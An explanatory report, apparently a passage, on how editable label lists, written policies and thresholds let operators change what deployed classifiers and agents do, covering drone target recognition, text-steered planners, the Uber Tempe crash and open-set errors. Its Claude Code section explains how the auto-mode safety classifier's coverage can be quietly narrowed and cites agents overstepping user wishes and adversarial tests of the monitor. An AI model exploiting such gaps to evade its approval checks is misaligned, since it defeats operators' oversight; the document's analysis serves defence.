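# Oversight risks when operators can redefine a deployed model's categories

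## What does it mean to change a deployed model's categories?

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. A spam filter sorts email into "spam" and "not spam", and software attached to a drone's camera might sort objects on the ground into trucks, people and rocks. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models, which learn to sort from examples instead of following handwritten rules. A developer collects examples labelled with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an answer) until the model's answers are mostly right. The developer then deploys the model, meaning it is put to use. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the deployed model, very often someone other than the developer.

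Traditionally, the developer set a model's categories during training. Many newer systems take their categories from text that the operator can edit while the system is running, such as a list of names, a written policy, or a description of what counts as a target. Editing that text can change what the system reports, blocks or pursues without changing the model's weights, so a model that passed its tests in March can classify the same photograph differently in April.

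The label list is the set of categories a model may assign at a given moment. A category definition determines what belongs in a category, and it can be a text, some examples, a rule or a numerical threshold. For example, "truck" can stay on the label list for a year while its definition changes every week.

### Where the categories live

A category can live in four places in a system, and the place largely decides what an edit costs and who can make it.

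The traditional place is the model's trained output layer. By the time an input reaches this last layer, the model has turned it into a list of numbers. The layer holds one row of weights for each of its K categories and uses each row to compute a score, z₁ to z_K. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The model chooses the category with the highest probability. The probabilities add up to one across the listed categories, so unless the designer adds some way to abstain, a model whose categories are truck, person and rock must label a wheelbarrow as one of the three. This design relies on the closed-set assumption, which is that every input belongs to a listed category. The model assigns no probability to a category that was missing from training, so adding one means collecting labelled examples and training again. Normally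 only an engineering team can do this. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that retraining for a new class can take days or weeks, even on high-performance computing clusters.

Open-vocabulary models use a list of names or short descriptions and compare each one with the input. *YOLOE-26* (2026), which presents a fast image model of this type, contrasts it with older detectors that cannot adapt to new concepts after training. As Tsourveloudis explains in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), the method rests on training with hundreds of millions of images paired with text, until a picture of a truck and the word "truck" land near each other in a shared space of numbers. At run time, one part of the model turns each label into a vector t (512 numbers in one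 version of CLIP, a widely used model). Another part turns each region of the image into a vector v. The system then measures how nearly the two point the same way:

similarity(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The result runs from −1 to +1, and the region takes the label with the highest score if that score clears a minimum. Adding a category means typing a few words or, in some systems, supplying an example picture. Anyone with access to the text box can do it in seconds. YOLO-World, another fast model, computes the label vectors beforehand and merges them into its weights, so an edit there changes some numbers inside the model but still requires no training. The same measure can compare two labels, and Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025), in *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, use it to warn users that two of their categories are too alike.

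A third place is a written policy in the prompt, the text that a language model receives along with each item. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a policy and the content to classify under it, and returns a decision with its reasoning. The older kind of moderation classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people labeled by following the policy, but it never receives the policy itself, so changing a rule means training it again. When the policy is in the prompt, the operator can change a rule by rewriting the text. (OpenAI uses "developer" for the business that writes the policy, which here is the operator.) However, reasoning through a policy for every item takes more time and computing power than running a small trained classifier.

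A system from the software company Salesforce, presented in *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026), shows most clearly how completely a category's meaning can move into the prompt. The prompt describes each category in ordinary language, and the model answers with a single reserved symbol from a pool of up to 500. During training, the researchers kept shuffling which symbol stood for which category. Models trained without this shuffling memorised the symbols and failed on new assignments. Shuffling keeps the symbols from acquiring fixed meanings, so the model relies on the prompt's descriptions to interpret them.

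Finally, part of a category's definition can be stored in a table or threshold that ordinary software applies to the model's output. *DroneGround* (Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks at drones and reports what they carry. Its model writes a caption such as "a drone carrying a box payload", and a keyword search turns the caption into a category. If someone deleted "bag" from the keywords, the model would still write captions about bags, but the reports would no longer mention them. Thresholds work similarly, because the system drops any answer whose confidence score falls below a chosen number. Such edits take almost no effort, and anyone who can open the settings can make them.

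### Kinds of edit

There are seven basic edits, and each one has a fairly ordinary example.

| Edit | Example | Where the example comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A new triangular land mine joins a list that had only round ones | Palladino and colleagues |
| Remove | A company retires a type of customer request from its routing system | Dai and colleagues |
| Rename | "Vessel" becomes "ship" | Tsourveloudis |
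| Redefine | The target vehicle now has its windows down, so tinted glass should count for less | Kim and colleagues |
| Split | "Chimney" becomes "working chimney" and "unworking chimney" | Tsourveloudis |
| Merge | Two types of customer request become one | Dai and colleagues |
| Move a threshold | The lowest confidence score that counts as a detection goes up from 0.1 | Palladino and colleagues |

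Redefining a category is the hardest of these changes to notice from outside, because the list of labels stays the same. It causes definition shift, where the same input has a different correct label because somebody edited the definition. This is easy to confuse with label shift, where the definitions stay the same but the mix of categories in the input changes. For example, a passing convoy raises the share of trucks without changing what counts as a truck.

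People tend to talk about "changing a category" without saying whether they mean its name, its definition or the consequence that follows from it, so it helps to keep the three apart.

In a model with a trained output layer, a category's name only labels a row of weights. An operator can change "spam" to "junk" on the screen and the model will sort every email as it did before. In an open-vocabulary model, the name may be a category's only definition, so renaming the category redefines it. Tsourveloudis tried to improve detection in one such model, Grounding DINO, by giving it synonyms for each category, in case it recognized a ship by one word but not another. The model found fewer objects than with the plain names.

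The consequence attached to a category is separate from its definition. In the system that Dai and colleagues tested, each type of request triggers a preset action, such as a follow-up or a call to another piece of software. OpenAI lets whoever runs its classifier decide what, if anything, to do with each classification. Suppose a website sends posts labelled "possible scam" to a human reviewer, and then someone changes the setting so that the site deletes them. The classifier is as accurate as before, and any test of its labels will confirm this, but the site now deletes the posts it mislabels as scams. The reverse case is probably easier to miss. Someone widens the definition of "possible scam" without changing the deletion rule, perhaps without knowing about it, and the site starts deleting posts that nobody decided to delete.

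### Draper's target-recognition system

Software from the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, a non-profit that develops technology for the US government, illustrates most of this. In November 2024, Palladino and colleagues at the laboratory described how it lets a non-technical user define targets in words, pictures or both, just before use. They believed it was the first operational target-recognition system built on open-vocabulary detection. The system is now dated, since its image model is from 2023, but their account of it is unusually complete.

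The first use was clearing unexploded bombs and shells from airfields, which is slow and very dangerous to do by hand. The US Navy had invited companies to automate the work, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy researchers ask industry to use unmanned systems* reported that the Navy would consider algorithms that users could train on site. Draper's system avoided training altogether. A user wrote a couple of sentences about each kind of munition and added any pictures they had. A drone filmed the runway as it flew back and forth 8 to 10 metres above it. The model drew boxes around objects in each frame and scored every box against every category. Other software matched boxes in neighbouring frames that seemed to show the same object, averaged their scores and picked a category from the average. Switching the system to a different job, such as tracking vehicles, meant writing different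 sentences.

Palladino and colleagues report results for 21 runway layouts containing 410 items of ordnance, using a confidence threshold of 0.1. Three measures matter here. Precision is the share of the system's uses of a label that were right. Recall is the share of the real items that received their correct label. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is only high when both are. Averaged over the categories, with each one weighted by its number of items, the F1 was 0.69. The model had no training on any of these munitions, so this is a respectable score. The average covers a wide spread, though:

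| Munition | Gist of the user's description | Items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLU63 | Silver bomb that looks like a baseball | 19 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| BLU26 | Small, round, like a small rock | 100 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| PTAB2.5KO | Brown or silver tube with long metal fins | 95 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ROCKEYE | Orange or blue cylinder, smaller nose, finned white end | 101 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
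| BLU97 | Long blue or yellow beer can with cloth at one end | 59 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 155MM | Bullet-shaped, olive to brown, yellow markings | 36 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The system identified the ball-shaped bombs well but confused the cylindrical ones with each other. The researchers trace this to the descriptions. The 155MM artillery shell has few visible features beyond its shape and colour, and the words for those also fit the PTAB2.5KO and the ROCKEYE, so the system often gave the shell one of those two names. The BLU97, the PTAB2.5KO and the ROCKEYE are all cylinders with something attached at the tail, and the system confused them for the same reason. More than half of its BLU97 labels were wrong. The description of the 155MM shell was true but made a poor category definition, because it also fit other items on the list. Nobody can therefore judge a definition by reading it alone,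 and adding a category can ruin a definition that used to work.

The 155MM row also illustrates a silent failure, an error that raises no alarm and does not show in the figures supervisors watch. Recall was 0.28, which means the system correctly labelled only about 10 of the 36 shells. It gave the other 26 or so another munition's name or missed them entirely. But precision was perfect, so a supervisor who checked every object labelled 155MM would have found a 155MM shell each time and might reasonably have concluded that the category worked. The overall average would not have raised much suspicion either, because these shells made up less than a tenth of the items. The researchers could see the problem because they had a record of what lay on each runway, which a team clearing a real airfield would not have.

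Draper next built a tool to help users write better descriptions. Kim and colleagues give the example of a soldier who asks for "tanks" without thinking of water tanks, fish tanks and tank tops. Their tool breaks a label's vector down into related concepts, which the user can untick, and ranks the pairs of labels that are most alike. In a small trial, six users started from the description "a jet plane" and tried to make a model pick out fighter jets in 75 pictures of aircraft. Adding distinguishing features in their own words sometimes helped, but average performance fell below that of the original description, by 0.7% in the first round, 3.4% in the second and 6.7% in the third. One addition that made the results worse was "sharp-pointed nose head", although it is a sensible description of a fighter jet. Unticking irrelevant concepts such as "another" and "seen" took as little as 5 to 10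 seconds a round and raised performance by 12.8% to 17.4%, though from a very low base.

Six people and one target are limited evidence. Still, the users were trying to help, their edits were reasonable, and they could not tell in advance which ones would do harm. The experimenters could tell because they had labelled pictures to test on. The tool works without labelled pictures, which is convenient in the field, but a user there would get no score for their edits.

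Draper's published accounts describe demonstrations and proposals to defence customers, but no fielded version. Draper's *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly* reports that the team showed a prototype in which a drone watches for hazards near a teammate on the ground. The demonstration took place at Dragon Spear 2024, an event sponsored by US Special Operations Command. The article also describes hypothetical uses, such as rescuers searching an amusement park for a lost child by hair colour and clothing, and police officers updating a search of public camera footage by radio when a suspect may have put on a hat. In August 2025, target recognition for the US Army's small drones had "not yet been fielded", according to the programme lead quoted in Lafontaine's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025), although soldiers had tried it in exercises.

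A related product has gone further. In September 2025 TurbineOne, a software company founded in 2021, announced a five-year Army contract for target recognition worth up to $98.9 million, though the contract tracker HigherGov listed only $500,000 as committed. Another Army contract followed in April 2026, and in July TurbineOne's *U.S. Army Airborne Forces Employ Edge AI in Current Operations* (2026) announced that deployed forces were using the software in the Middle East. These announcements are company press releases and give no accuracy figures. TurbineOne says soldiers build, tune and deploy models themselves without writing code, so they change categories by retraining rather than by editing a label, as with Draper's product. This difference may matter less for oversight than it seems, because retraining used to put category changes in the hands of engineers, but here an operator near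 the front again makes the change.

### The case for editable categories

The main reason to let operators change a model's categories, despite results like the 155MM's, is that retraining takes too long. Palladino and colleagues argue that in a conflict there is no time to retrain a model whenever a new munition or vehicle appears, and that a system trained to recognize only round mines is of little use once the mines are triangular. Content moderation has the same problem. OpenAI recommends written policies for harms that are new or changing quickly, and for operators who have too few examples to train a good classifier.

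Some rules are also local, and no central developer is likely to train for them. A gaming forum may want to catch posts about cheating in one game, and a review site may have its own criteria for spotting fake reviews. In the Salesforce case, the types of customer request keep changing, so a trained output layer would need constant maintenance. The version with descriptions in the prompt chose the right type for 85.5% of 587 real requests, about two percentage points behind the best large general model that Dai and colleagues tested. It answered in about half a second.

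Editing a deployed model's categories can also be a safety measure. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the actual risks. This would be much harder if every adjustment required retraining a classifier.

Leaving the list unchanged also carries risk, because new kinds of object can appear that it doesn't cover. Pandat and colleagues tested their language-based system on drone payloads of kinds that were absent from training. It scored an F1 of 80.4%, compared with 42.7% for a conventional detector with fixed categories. Some of that gap may come from the system's different kind of model and its zooming in on each drone before describing it, rather than from open categories.

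The argument depends on the model recognising what the operator types, and this is its weakest point. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat its policy-reading model. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that even the best target-recognition systems of this type failed on objects very unlike those in their training data. Tsourveloudis ran five open-vocabulary detectors on aerial photographs with a list of 80 categories, many of them overlapping, and the best reached an F1 of 27.6%. All five had trained mainly on pictures taken from the ground, which explains much of the poor performance. The length of the list also mattered. Grounding DINO found 218 of 86,558 objects when given all 80 labels, and between 2,650 and 3,409 when given only the labels of things in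 each picture, about three on average. An operator in the field cannot shorten the list that way, because it would require knowing what is in the picture before running the system.

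## How can a new category definition change what a system does?

When a model only reports what it finds, a bad category definition produces a bad report, and a person can still decide what to do. But many systems act directly on their labels. A drone flies towards whatever its model labels a target, and a coding assistant uploads a file once a classifier labels the destination as trusted. In such systems, the category definition is part of the objective, the quantity the system chooses its actions to increase.

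### The definition inside the objective

Suppose a planner, a program that compares possible courses of action and picks one, has the goal "visit as many targets as possible". A definition D sorts every input into "target" or "not target". For each plan π the planner works out a score:

J(π, D) = E[number of inputs met under π that D calls "target"]

E is the expected value, the average over everything the planner predicts it might meet. The planner picks the plan with the highest J. The goal mentions targets, but which things count as targets is undefined until someone supplies D. If an operator replaces D with a new definition D′, the best plan can change even though the model's weights, the code and the stated goal stay the same.

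For any one plan, the effect of the edit is:

J(π, D′) − J(π, D) = E[inputs that newly count] − E[inputs that no longer count]

A new category definition can change a system's plan only through the inputs that the old and new definitions classify differently. The best plan changes only if those inputs favour another plan by more than the current best plan's margin. Many edits therefore leave the plan unchanged, which probably makes it easier to approve the next one without careful review.

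For example, a drone might have enough battery to search only one of two sites for artillery shells. The operator worries that the model is missing some shells, so they change the target from "artillery shell" to "tapered metal cylinder". The new wording fits every shell, but also the empty gas canisters lying around both sites.

| Site | Shells | Canisters | Targets under "artillery shell" | Targets under "tapered metal cylinder" |
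|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Under the old definition, A has 6 targets and B has 2, so the drone goes to A. The edit adds 1 target at A and 9 at B. A now has 7 and B has 11, so the drone goes to B.

The flight finds two shells when it could have found six. But the number of targets on the supervisor's screen has gone up from 6 to 11, and anyone comparing it with last week's flight would think the new wording had helped. The comparison is meaningless because the two numbers are counts of different things, but the screen doesn't show this.

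It also matters that the drone chooses where to go. If the same model were sorting a complete set of photographs from both sites, the wider definition would still catch all eight shells, and the only drawback would be the time someone spent discarding ten canisters. When a system acts on its labels, a wider definition can make it miss shells, which people who are used to filters may not expect.

Recognition errors can also redirect the drone. Suppose the definition is still "artillery shell", but the model mistakes a share e of the canisters for shells. Site A then scores 6 + e and site B scores 2 + 9e, so B scores higher once e passes one half. This threshold falls as the model misses more real shells. If it recognises only 28% of them, as Palladino and colleagues found for one type in Draper's system, B scores higher once e passes 0.14.

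### Systems that already steer by text

The two-site planner is made up, but researchers have built drones that choose their route from a typed description. *RAVEN* (Kim, Alama and colleagues, 2025) describes one that builds a three-dimensional map as it flies. Each cell of the map holds numbers that summarise what the camera saw there, but no object names. When the operator types "water tower", the software compares the text with every cell, groups the cells that match well enough into likely objects, and sends the drone to the nearest one. If nothing nearby matches, the drone heads for promising things in the distance.

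Because the map doesn't depend on the target, new text can redirect the drone without remapping. In one simulated mission, the target changed from "radio tower" to "bridge" partway through, and the drone searched its existing map for a bridge. Across 30 simulated missions with a change of target, the drone reached about 53% of its target objects on average, compared with 54% across 40 missions with a single type of target. In field tests at a firefighters' training site, a real drone flew towards a water tower and a red building. The researchers warn that false matches at long range can be especially harmful, because the drone may fly a long way towards them.

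*AirHunt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the planner in the example. Its drone takes an instruction such as "a lost red backpack in the forest". A vision-language model (which handles both pictures and text) estimates how likely the target is to be in each region it can see, and the software collects these estimates in a map. The planner visits the most promising regions first when their estimates clearly stand out, and otherwise mostly minimises travel.

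The same model then checks whether an object matches the instruction, and a confirmed match ends the search. This is efficient, but the check can't catch a bad definition. A drone told to find a "tapered metal cylinder" would fly to a canister, confirm the match and count the mission as a success.

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, has a formal version of the same arrangement. In one task from *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), the agent earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. A reward machine, which works like a small flowchart, tracks these steps. It refers only to events such as "coffee" and "office", which a separate labelling function derives from what happens in the environment. If someone edited the labelling function so that the water cooler counted as "coffee",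 the reward machine would stay the same, but the agent would now earn the reward for going to the water cooler and then to the office. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also separates labels from the task.

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the labelling function is the agent's only access to these high-level facts, so its decisions can only be as good as the labels. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested this with agents that dig for gold. With perfect labels, every method performed close to the best possible. A method that turned uncertain labels into a plain yes or no failed whenever an error was large enough to flip the answer. Methods that tracked their uncertainty could do better, but tracking uncertainty would help little against an edited definition, because the model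 may be quite certain that the canister is a tapered metal cylinder.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Software agents also depend on definitions, and Claude Code is a well-documented case. It is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many of the agent's actions before they run, in place of a person clicking "approve". According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor.

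The case for having a classifier approve commands instead of users is fairly strong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each tester got one prompt in which the experimenters had swapped in a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. However, auto mode's classifier needs a definition of what counts as dangerous in a particular company, and much of that definition comes from text the operator writes.

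Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's prompt as a fixed template with slots for the operator's own policy. One slot, "environment", lists the code repositories, cloud storage and internet domains that the organisation trusts. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* advises operators to write the entries in prose, as if describing their systems to a new engineer. The classifier uses these entries to determine what counts as "external" and treats any unlisted destination as a place where data could leak. By default, it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the project's remote copies that existed when the session started.

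Suppose a company adds a storage bucket to its list of internal destinations. If the agent runs the same command to upload the same file to that bucket before and after the change, the first upload counts as external and the second as internal. Anthropic writes that the same transfer of code can be routine or a leak "depending on where it lands".

Operators can also write rules in prose. There are three lists of rules, and the user's own request acts as a fourth tier:

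| Tier | Effect | Can the user's request override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard_deny | Blocks unconditionally | No, and exceptions don't apply either | Sending the project's contents to an outside code-review service |
| soft_deny | Blocks risky or destructive actions | Yes, if the request is specific enough | Changing production infrastructure without the usual review |
| allow | Makes exceptions to soft_deny | Not needed, since it already permits the action | Deploying to a test area that is isolated from production |
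| Explicit user intent | Lifts the soft blocks that remain | This tier is the request | "Force-push this branch" |

A force-push overwrites a project's shared history, so other people can lose work. A general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, because the user has to describe the exact action.

The effect of hard_deny depends on the environment list, even though the tiers suggest that nobody can override hard_deny while auto mode is on. The built-in hard_deny rule forbids data exfiltration (sending code or secrets outside the organisation), and no user request can lift it. But the list helps determine what counts as outside, and by default the classifier permits sending data to the places on it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore change how much the strictest rule covers without editing the rule itself. Anthropic limits the damage somewhat, since trusting a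 destination permits sending data there but not deleting things or using credentials there. Making a repository private also never permits putting secrets or personal data in it.

An operator can also change the rules by leaving the marker "$defaults" out of a custom list. If the marker is there, Claude Code inserts the built-in entries at that point and keeps them up to date. Without it, the custom list replaces the built-in one for that section. Someone who meant only to add a hard_deny rule could therefore remove the rule against exfiltration, and a colleague who reviewed only the new line would find nothing wrong with it.

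Claude Code has some protections against this. The settings screen inserts the marker when a user adds the first rule to a section. Each section is treated separately, so replacing the environment list leaves the rules in place. One command prints the rules in force, and another has an AI model check for ambiguous or redundant entries. The first command is probably more useful to a reviewer because it shows the result of an edit, not just its wording.

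Anthropic lets an organisation set entries for everyone and lets individual developers add their own. Developers can't remove the organisation's entries, but they can add an exception that overrides one of its soft_deny rules. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". For a firm boundary, administrators have a separate set of deny rules that block matching commands before the classifier runs. These rules match patterns in a command and don't depend on how a model interprets a sentence, so they are firmer but narrower.

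The classifier ignores auto mode settings stored in the repository, which may come from a stranger. If those settings counted, a downloaded project could bring its own allow rules and so influence how it is inspected. Versions before 2.1.207 did read one settings file from the project's folder, but Anthropic has since stopped this. The classifier also doesn't treat a remote destination as trusted just because the agent added or redirected it during a session, and the default rules block the agent from changing its own permissions. Project files can still influence the classifier, though, because it reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that also guides the agent.

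In an early test on a small sample, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. These errors were about what counts as "explicit user intent", which is itself a category.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warned at launch that risky actions might get through if there was too little context about the operator's environment. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety testing company, later attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

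Operators are more likely to learn that a list is too narrow than that it is too broad. When the classifier blocks something because a list is too narrow, the user gets a notice, and the documentation suggests that repeated blocks usually mean some context is missing. An action allowed by an overly broad list runs without anyone being notified. Over time this probably makes lists longer, and the entries that shouldn't be there are the least likely to be noticed.

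### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fixed the car's categories before the drive, and no operator redefined them. The labels changed only because the software kept classifying the woman differently. The crash is relevant because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented in unusual detail how the labels affected the car's actions.

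According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and used these labels to assign goals. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would generally get the goal of continuing along that lane. The software predicted an object's path by combining its goal with its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history to make new predictions.

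NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
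| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the system kept tracking her until impact. But each time the software gave her a new label, it treated her as an object with no history, so it couldn't work out that she was moving. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal attached to it was wrong, so the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Until the last 1.2 seconds, none of its predictions put her fully in the car's path.

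Labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crosswalk. But if it had kept that label on her throughout, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

Labels were only part of the cause. Because of false alarms, Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking after it detected an emergency. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if that could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

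Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. When the company simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The newer software differed in several ways, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself.

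In a car like this, an operator who recategorized something would also change how the car predicted its movement. Suppose a delivery company reclassified electric scooters from "vehicle" to "other" to make its reports tidier. The car would then treat every scooter as stationary and ignore it unless it was already in the car's path. The person making the edit might not know about the path-prediction software.

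### Wrong goals and bad definitions

A drone could fly to site B for different reasons, and its flight could look identical in each case. Its definition might still be "artillery shell", but its training left it with a tendency to head for large amounts of metal. Or it might be correctly following a bad definition, "tapered metal cylinder".

One way to tell them apart is to restore the old definition and ask for a new plan. The faithful drone will go to A. If the drone still goes to B, the fault is in the system, though not necessarily in its goals, since it may be mistaking canisters for shells. Testing it on labelled pictures would help show whether it is. This method only works if someone has kept the old definition.

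If the drone has the wrong goal, it needs retraining or replacing, but if the definition is bad, someone has to fix the text. Until then, a better model could make things worse, because it would find the canisters more reliably.

Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: it might be overeager, make an honest mistake, be hijacked by hostile text in a file or web page, or be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Auto mode is designed to block the action in all four cases. The list doesn't include an operator marking the wrong storage bucket as trusted. In that case, the agent does what the user asked and the classifier correctly applies the operator's definition, but the data ends up in the wrong place.

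## What happens to things that fit none of the categories?

Every label list leaves things out. A drone looking for artillery shells also flies over drainpipes and dead birds, which its operator won't have listed. When the model gives one of them a listed name, it makes an open-set error. An operator can cause many of these errors by deleting one category, because the model will still encounter objects that belonged to it.

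### Open-set recognition

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalized the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). At the time, almost all experiments tested image models only on categories included in their training data. The researchers distinguished classification, which divides things among a given set of categories, from recognition, which picks out a few known categories from a much larger number of unknown things. For example, a biologist who wants to recognize one species of fish cannot collect negative examples of everything else the camera might record.

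They argued that a classifier must be able to reject an input, not just return the most likely category. Suppose a program learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds. A support vector machine, the type of classifier they studied, does this by placing a flat boundary between the two groups. It labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, however little it resembles any dog in the training data, so it may well label a raccoon a dog. If the program also measures its confidence by distance from the boundary, it can assign high confidence to its label for a very strange object.

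They called the region far from all known examples open space, and measured the danger like this:

open space risk = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

If a classifier separates dogs from everything else with a single flat boundary, the dogs' side extends forever, and nearly all of it is far from any training example. Anything unfamiliar that falls on that side is labeled a dog. One remedy is to add a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, then adjust both to balance the risk of mislabeling unfamiliar things against mistakes on the training data.

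They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories / (testing categories + target categories))

Testing categories are the kinds of thing that turn up in use, and target categories are the ones the model has to identify. For a model trained to identify trucks, people and rocks, openness is 1 − √(6/6) = 0 if only those three turn up, and 1 − √(6/15), or about 0.37, if twelve kinds do. Outside a laboratory the number of kinds is enormous, so openness gets close to 1.

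### Ways to reject an input

The softmax formula hides the problem, because it divides all the probability among whatever names are on the list. Suppose a camera sees a rock, and the model's raw scores are 2 for truck, 0 for person and 4 for rock. These are the probabilities before and after the operator deletes "rock":

| Label list | Truck | Person | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, person, rock | 12% | 2% | 87% |
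| Truck, person | 88% | 12% | not listed |

The model now classifies the rock as a truck, with slightly higher confidence than when it classified it as a rock.

The simplest way to reject an input is a confidence threshold, but a threshold of, say, 70% wouldn't help with the rock. Another method uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the list:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many names, and the system rejects inputs whose entropy is too high. For the rock, entropy falls from 0.44 to 0.37 (using natural logarithms) after the deletion, so this test would also treat the wrong answer as the more certain one. A threshold on the raw score would work better here because the score for "truck" is 2 both before and after the deletion.

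The designer can instead add a "none of these" label, such as "other" or "background", and reject whatever fits it best. But the inputs this label must catch have nothing in common. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way". *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey, argues that neither rejecting uncertain inputs nor adding a catch-all category is really enough, because the model's output for an unknown input need not be uncertain.

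### Models that accept any label

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that open-vocabulary models still make the closed-set assumption, even though their training pictures include almost every kind of object. Such a model compares an image only with the names on its list. The gaps are now in the list, which the operator writes, instead of in the training data.

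Their test uses the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000 categories, and runs each one twice. In the first run, the model chooses from all 1,000 category names. In the second, the researchers remove the image's own label from the list, so every answer is wrong. A good rejection method would discard the answers from the second run and keep the correct ones from the first. Recall is the share of correct answers that survive the threshold, and precision is the share of surviving answers that are correct.

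Six classifiers did badly at separating correct answers from open-set errors, even with the confidence measure that suited each one best. When the confidence threshold was low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, precision was between 46% and 58%, so about half of the answers kept were open-set errors. Raising the threshold enough to reach 95% precision kept at most 11% of the correct answers.

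Precision depends on the mix of inputs, and a deployed system may receive more or fewer unlisted objects than this test contained. The same results imply that, whatever the mix, about 53% to 69% of images with no right answer on the list would pass the threshold that kept 95% of correct answers. The test is hard because ImageNet has many similar categories, so taking one breed of dog off the list leaves plenty of other breeds to confuse it with.

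Softmax probabilities and entropy worked better than raw similarity, even though deleting a label doesn't inflate the raw score. The raw scores apparently varied too much between images for a single threshold to work.

Miller and colleagues also tested seven object detectors, which draw boxes around things as well as naming them. Without a score threshold, the detectors made about 20 to 300 open-set errors per image, although most had a built-in "background" option. At 95% recall, at most about one in five detections was correct. The classifiers had mostly been too confident about unlisted objects, whereas the detectors scored many correct detections so low that a threshold couldn't separate them from the errors.

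The researchers then tried adding "none of these" labels made of random letters, such as "braxl". With 2,500 of them, a classifier called ImageBind made 22,872 open-set errors instead of 50,000. But its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because it matched about 4,000 of those images to nonsense words. Using random vectors in place of words could be worse. With a hundred of them, a detector called Detic made no open-set errors but kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections.

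Listing every possible category probably won't work. When Miller and colleagues added more and more related nouns to the list, the classifiers got worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones.

These models are old, and there is some reason to expect newer ones to do better, since the more accurate classifiers were also better at rejecting unlisted objects. But the detector with the best ordinary accuracy was the worst at rejection.

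### The vase and the bowl

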